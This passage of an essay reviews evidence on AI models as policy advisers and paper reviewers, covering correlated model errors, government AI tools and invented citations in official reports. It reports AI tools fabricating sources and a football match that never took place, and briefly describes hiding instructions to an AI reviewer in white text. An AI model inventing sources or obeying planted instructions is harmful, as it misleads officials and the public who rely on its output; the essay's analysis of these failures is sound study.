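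Two human experts' ratings correlated at 0.43. GPT-5 Pro's ratings correlated with a single expert's at about 0.44, after adjusting for the fact that averaging several experts removes some noise. The model therefore agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did. That is a low standard, because two experts' overall ratings of the same paper differed by 11 points out of 100 on average, and by 30 or more in extreme cases, and reviewers who agree can still miss the same flaw.

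GPT-5 Pro also rated papers higher than the experts did, averaging 80.6 against their 74.2, and it avoided very high and very low scores. This is a problem for a ministry that wants a reviewer to stop bad ideas, because a terrible paper would get a mediocre score. Written criticisms varied more. On a subset of 14 papers, a newer model sometimes raised nearly all the experts' main concerns and sometimes missed important ones. That finding rests partly on AI, because an AI model judged which criticisms matched. Klotzbücher and colleagues also warn that an author could hide instructions to the AI reviewer in a paper, for instance in white text on a white background. A lobby group could do the same in a report it sends to a ministry.

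AI reviewers did better in the natural sciences. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers by human and AI reviewers. On a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, while the best human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, but their correct ones were more often important. The AI reviewers tended to misunderstand the conventions of a narrow field or lose track of details in a long paper and its appendices.

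Errors deep in an argument are harder to find. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (Toda, 2026) tested several models on four published theory papers in which Toda had helped to find or correct an error. One paper, by a Nobel laureate, contained an error that had survived for more than 40 years. No model located a true error without substantial human guidance. Toda's questions steered the best model to an error, and he adds that someone who only skimmed the transcripts might think the model would have found it alone. He did this work before June 2026, and the models that have since proved famous conjectures may well do better.

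AI has already become better at checking calculations. In an earlier comparison by Abel Brodeur and colleagues, AI-led teams reproduced only 37% of the results they were given and found fewer errors than human teams. Human teams with AI help missed more major errors than those without it. By September 2026, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had run an AI system on the data and code of 4,452 published articles, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460. Some of these may be trivial differences in an appendix, so someone still has to decide which ones matter.

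Good scores on standard tests do not guarantee good professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. So a ministry still has reason to ask a labour economist for a rival analysis of wage insurance. The ministry should not let its AI adviser choose between the two analyses, just as the Zurich lab did not let Claude judge its own papers.

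### Whether models make the same mistakes

Goldman's argument about agreement depends on how much different advisers' errors overlap, and researchers have now measured this for AI models in several settings.

| What the researchers measured | AI models | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation between forecasting errors | 0.77 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Overlap between two reviewers' criticisms of a paper | 21% | 3% |
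| Wrong answers on Colombian law that matched those of other failing models | 87% | – |

The forecasting figures come from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which tested GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. They show how little a ministry gains by averaging models. If k forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging them multiplies the expected squared error by

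(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

Averaging forecasts from three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 removes only 15% of the squared error. Averaging forecasts from three people with a correlation of 0.2 would remove 53%, and from three fully independent forecasters 67%. Newer models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors.

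A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions.

In Litvak's test with planted errors, the AI reviewers together caught many more errors than the best one did alone. He pooled their objections instead of taking a vote. A majority vote overrides a correct minority, but when objections are pooled, one reviewer is enough to catch an error, provided someone then checks whether the objection is right. A ministry should therefore examine each objection its AI reviewers raise, rather than count how many reviewers approve.

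The 11 systems in Litvak's comparison produced 3,641 comments on ten papers, about 364 per paper, including duplicates and an unknown number of false alarms. The best reviewer cost about 30 cents a paper, so nearly the whole expense would be an official's time to check the comments. When one model reviewed the same paper three times, the repeat reviews found nothing new, so the ministry should pay for different models instead of repeated runs.

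### Tools inside governments

The British foundation Nesta built Policy Atlas, an AI tool that finds and summarises evidence on what other governments have tried. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) reports pilots in which 40 people at Britain's health department and another 10 in the Cabinet Office used the tool for live policy questions. Users said it saved a great deal of time. One, a research officer, added that understanding and weighing the evidence still took as long as before.

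These are the developers' own accounts of what users told them. The pilots had no comparison group, and nobody has reported whether the resulting advice was better. Still, the research officer's remark is plausible and important. If the tool finds five times as many studies and each takes as long to assess as before, officials will either spend more time or assess each study less carefully.

Nesta has tried to make evidence easier to weigh. Its *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* explains that in the first version, a model gave each document up to five stars, but the ratings were inconsistent and users couldn't tell where they came from. In the current version, the model reads the title and abstract and only identifies the type of document. Fixed rules then score that type, with systematic reviews at the top and expert opinion at the bottom, and deduct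 points for small samples. The model's explanation appears beside the score, so an official can disagree with it.

The model put 69 of 90 test documents (76.7%) in the right category. When the tool scores a group of similar policies, it starts from the highest-scoring document, which can magnify the model's mistakes. If a group contains ten weak documents and each has a 5% chance of looking like a strong one, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Nesta reduces this risk by ignoring classifications the model is unsure of and capping the score of any group that rests on a single study.

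Even if categorized correctly, a wage insurance trial with a contaminated control group would get the same score as a sound trial of the same size, because nothing in the abstract would distinguish them.

*The Washington Post* reported in July 2025 that the US Department of Government Efficiency, set up by President Trump, had an AI tool for choosing which federal regulations to abolish, with a goal of abolishing about half. An employee at the housing department, which had tried the tool, said it sometimes misidentified correct wording as a misreading of the law. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft new rules with Gemini. The department's top lawyer told staff that the rules needed to be "good enough," not perfect.

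American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and answer public comments before it takes effect. This gives airlines, unions and safety groups a chance to find mistakes that the agency missed. They are likely to find the ones that would cost them money, but may miss those that harm people who don't read draft regulations.

### Plans for a pandemic

In response to COVID-19, the XPRIZE Foundation and the technology company Cognizant held a competition for AI systems that propose policy. The Pandemic Response Challenge ran from November 2020 to March 2021 and offered $500,000 in prizes. Teams used an Oxford University database that recorded which restrictions each government had imposed and when.

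In the opening round, teams built models to predict cases in more than 200 countries and regions, given the restrictions in force. The organisers scored these predictions against cases that appeared afterwards, so this was a fair forecasting test. In the final round, the teams' systems had to recommend restrictions. One method, which Cognizant's researchers had developed, worked like this:

1. Train a model on past data to predict cases from recent cases and restrictions.
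2. Create many small neural networks, each of which looks at recent cases and proposes restrictions, such as closing schools or requiring masks.
3. Use the prediction model to estimate how many cases each network's plan would lead to, and add up the cost of its restrictions.
4. Keep the networks with the best results, combine and slightly alter them, and repeat.

Each team could offer up to ten plans for a place, from loose to strict. The organisers compared plans on cases and cost. Suppose one plan leads to 1,000 cases a day at a cost of 10, and another to 1,200 cases at a cost of 12. The first is better on both counts. If the second plan's cost were only 6, neither would be better on both, and a government would have to decide how many more cases it would accept to keep more of society open. Judges also assessed the teams' work.

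Offering several plans was a good way to leave part of the value judgement to politicians. Another part was built into the weights, which set how heavily each restriction counted against a plan. A government that considers closing schools far worse than closing offices needs different weights, and would get different plans.

The weakness was that the organisers estimated case numbers with their own prediction model, because no country tried the plans for the contest. Governments tend to tighten restrictions when cases are rising, and frightened people stay at home without an order, so a model can predict cases well but be wrong about the effect of closing schools. A search through thousands of plans will also favour those whose benefits the model overestimates. An AI adviser that searches through benefit rules has the same problem. In 2024, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant combined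 169 of the systems from the contest and evolved them further. The new systems did better than the originals, but again according to a prediction model.

The winning team, from Valencia, had the closest link to a government. Its leader, the computer scientist Nuria Oliver, had been advising the regional president on AI and COVID-19 since March 2020, and her group had supplied forecasts and survey results throughout. This influence began before the contest and did not depend on it. There seems to be no published account of a government adopting one of the contest's plans and measuring the effect. The contest showed that AI systems can quickly produce detailed plans for the whole world, but not whether those plans would have saved lives.

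### Sources that did not exist

The best-known failures of AI in official work are invented citations. Language models can produce a reference with a plausible title, authors and journal even when the work does not exist.

In 2025, Australia's employment department published a review of the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department had paid Deloitte about A$440,000 for the review. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a law professor he knew with a book Rudge had never heard of, then found many more false references. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and Deloitte refunded part of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

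The news site NOTUS checked the references in the *Make America Healthy Again* report on children's health, which the White House published in May 2025, and found that seven of the cited works did not exist. An epidemiologist credited with one of them confirmed that she hadn't written it. Other journalists found text in some web addresses suggesting that OpenAI's software had been used. The White House blamed formatting issues and issued a corrected report.

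Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province, had two cases that year. Its ten-year education plan, which called for the ethical use of AI, cited at least 15 sources that journalists and academics could not find. One was a film that appears as a made-up example in a university's guide to writing references. Nobody has confirmed that AI was responsible. A local news site, *The Independent*, then found at least four false citations in a health-care staffing plan that had cost the province about C$1.6 million. Researchers named as authors said the papers did not exist. Deloitte, which wrote the plan, said it had used AI for a small number of citations and stood by its recommendations.

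In Britain, West Midlands Police advised that supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match in Birmingham. Its evidence included an earlier match against West Ham that never took place. Journalists and members of parliament challenged the claim. The chief constable first told parliament that the force did not use AI, but in January 2026 he admitted that the false match came from Microsoft's Copilot.

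| Error | Who noticed | Check that caught it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented book in the Australian review | An academic who knew the supposed author | Knowledge of the field |
| Missing sources in the American report and Newfoundland's education plan | Journalists and academics | Searching for each source |
| Invented papers in the American report and Newfoundland's health plan | Journalists | Asking the named authors |
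| Football match that never took place | Journalists and members of parliament | Comparing the claim with public records |
| Severe errors in APE papers | Researchers using an AI verifier | Automated review of the papers |

In the first four rows, people outside the government found the error after the document had already been published or used. The checks took little effort, since anyone can search for a title and the answer is nearly always a clear yes or no.

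### Why shallow errors surface first

A wrong assumption about how employers respond to wage insurance would be much harder to expose, because nobody can look it up. A critic would need the data, the code and several weeks to check it, and might only show that experts disagree, without proving a mistake. If the government adopted the scheme and re-employment fell, ministers could blame the economy.

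The public record is therefore a biased sample of errors. Suppose 100 reports each contain one invented citation and one badly wrong causal claim. If outsiders find half the invented citations and 2% of the causal errors, newspapers will have 50 stories about citations and two about causal errors, even though both are equally common and the causal errors would probably do more damage.

In both Deloitte cases, the client or the firm said that the recommendations still held. That could be true, since an argument can be sound even if one of its references is false. But removing the false references shows only that the text didn't need them. Someone would have had to redo the analysis to find out whether the advice was right, and no government has published such a check.

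Invented citations have been accidentally useful as a sign of carelessness. Suppose half of all reports are careless, and that an invented citation appears in 40% of careless reports but only 2% of careful ones. Finding one raises the chance that a report is careless from 50% to 95%, which gives a reader good reason to distrust the rest of it.

Systems like Paperwright now check every citation automatically. This is an improvement, but it also removes a sign of carelessness. Once software has removed invented citations from both careful and careless reports, a clean reference list leaves the chance that a report is careless at 50%. A ministry would need a test that software can't pass so easily, such as having an independent analyst work out the main estimate again from the data.
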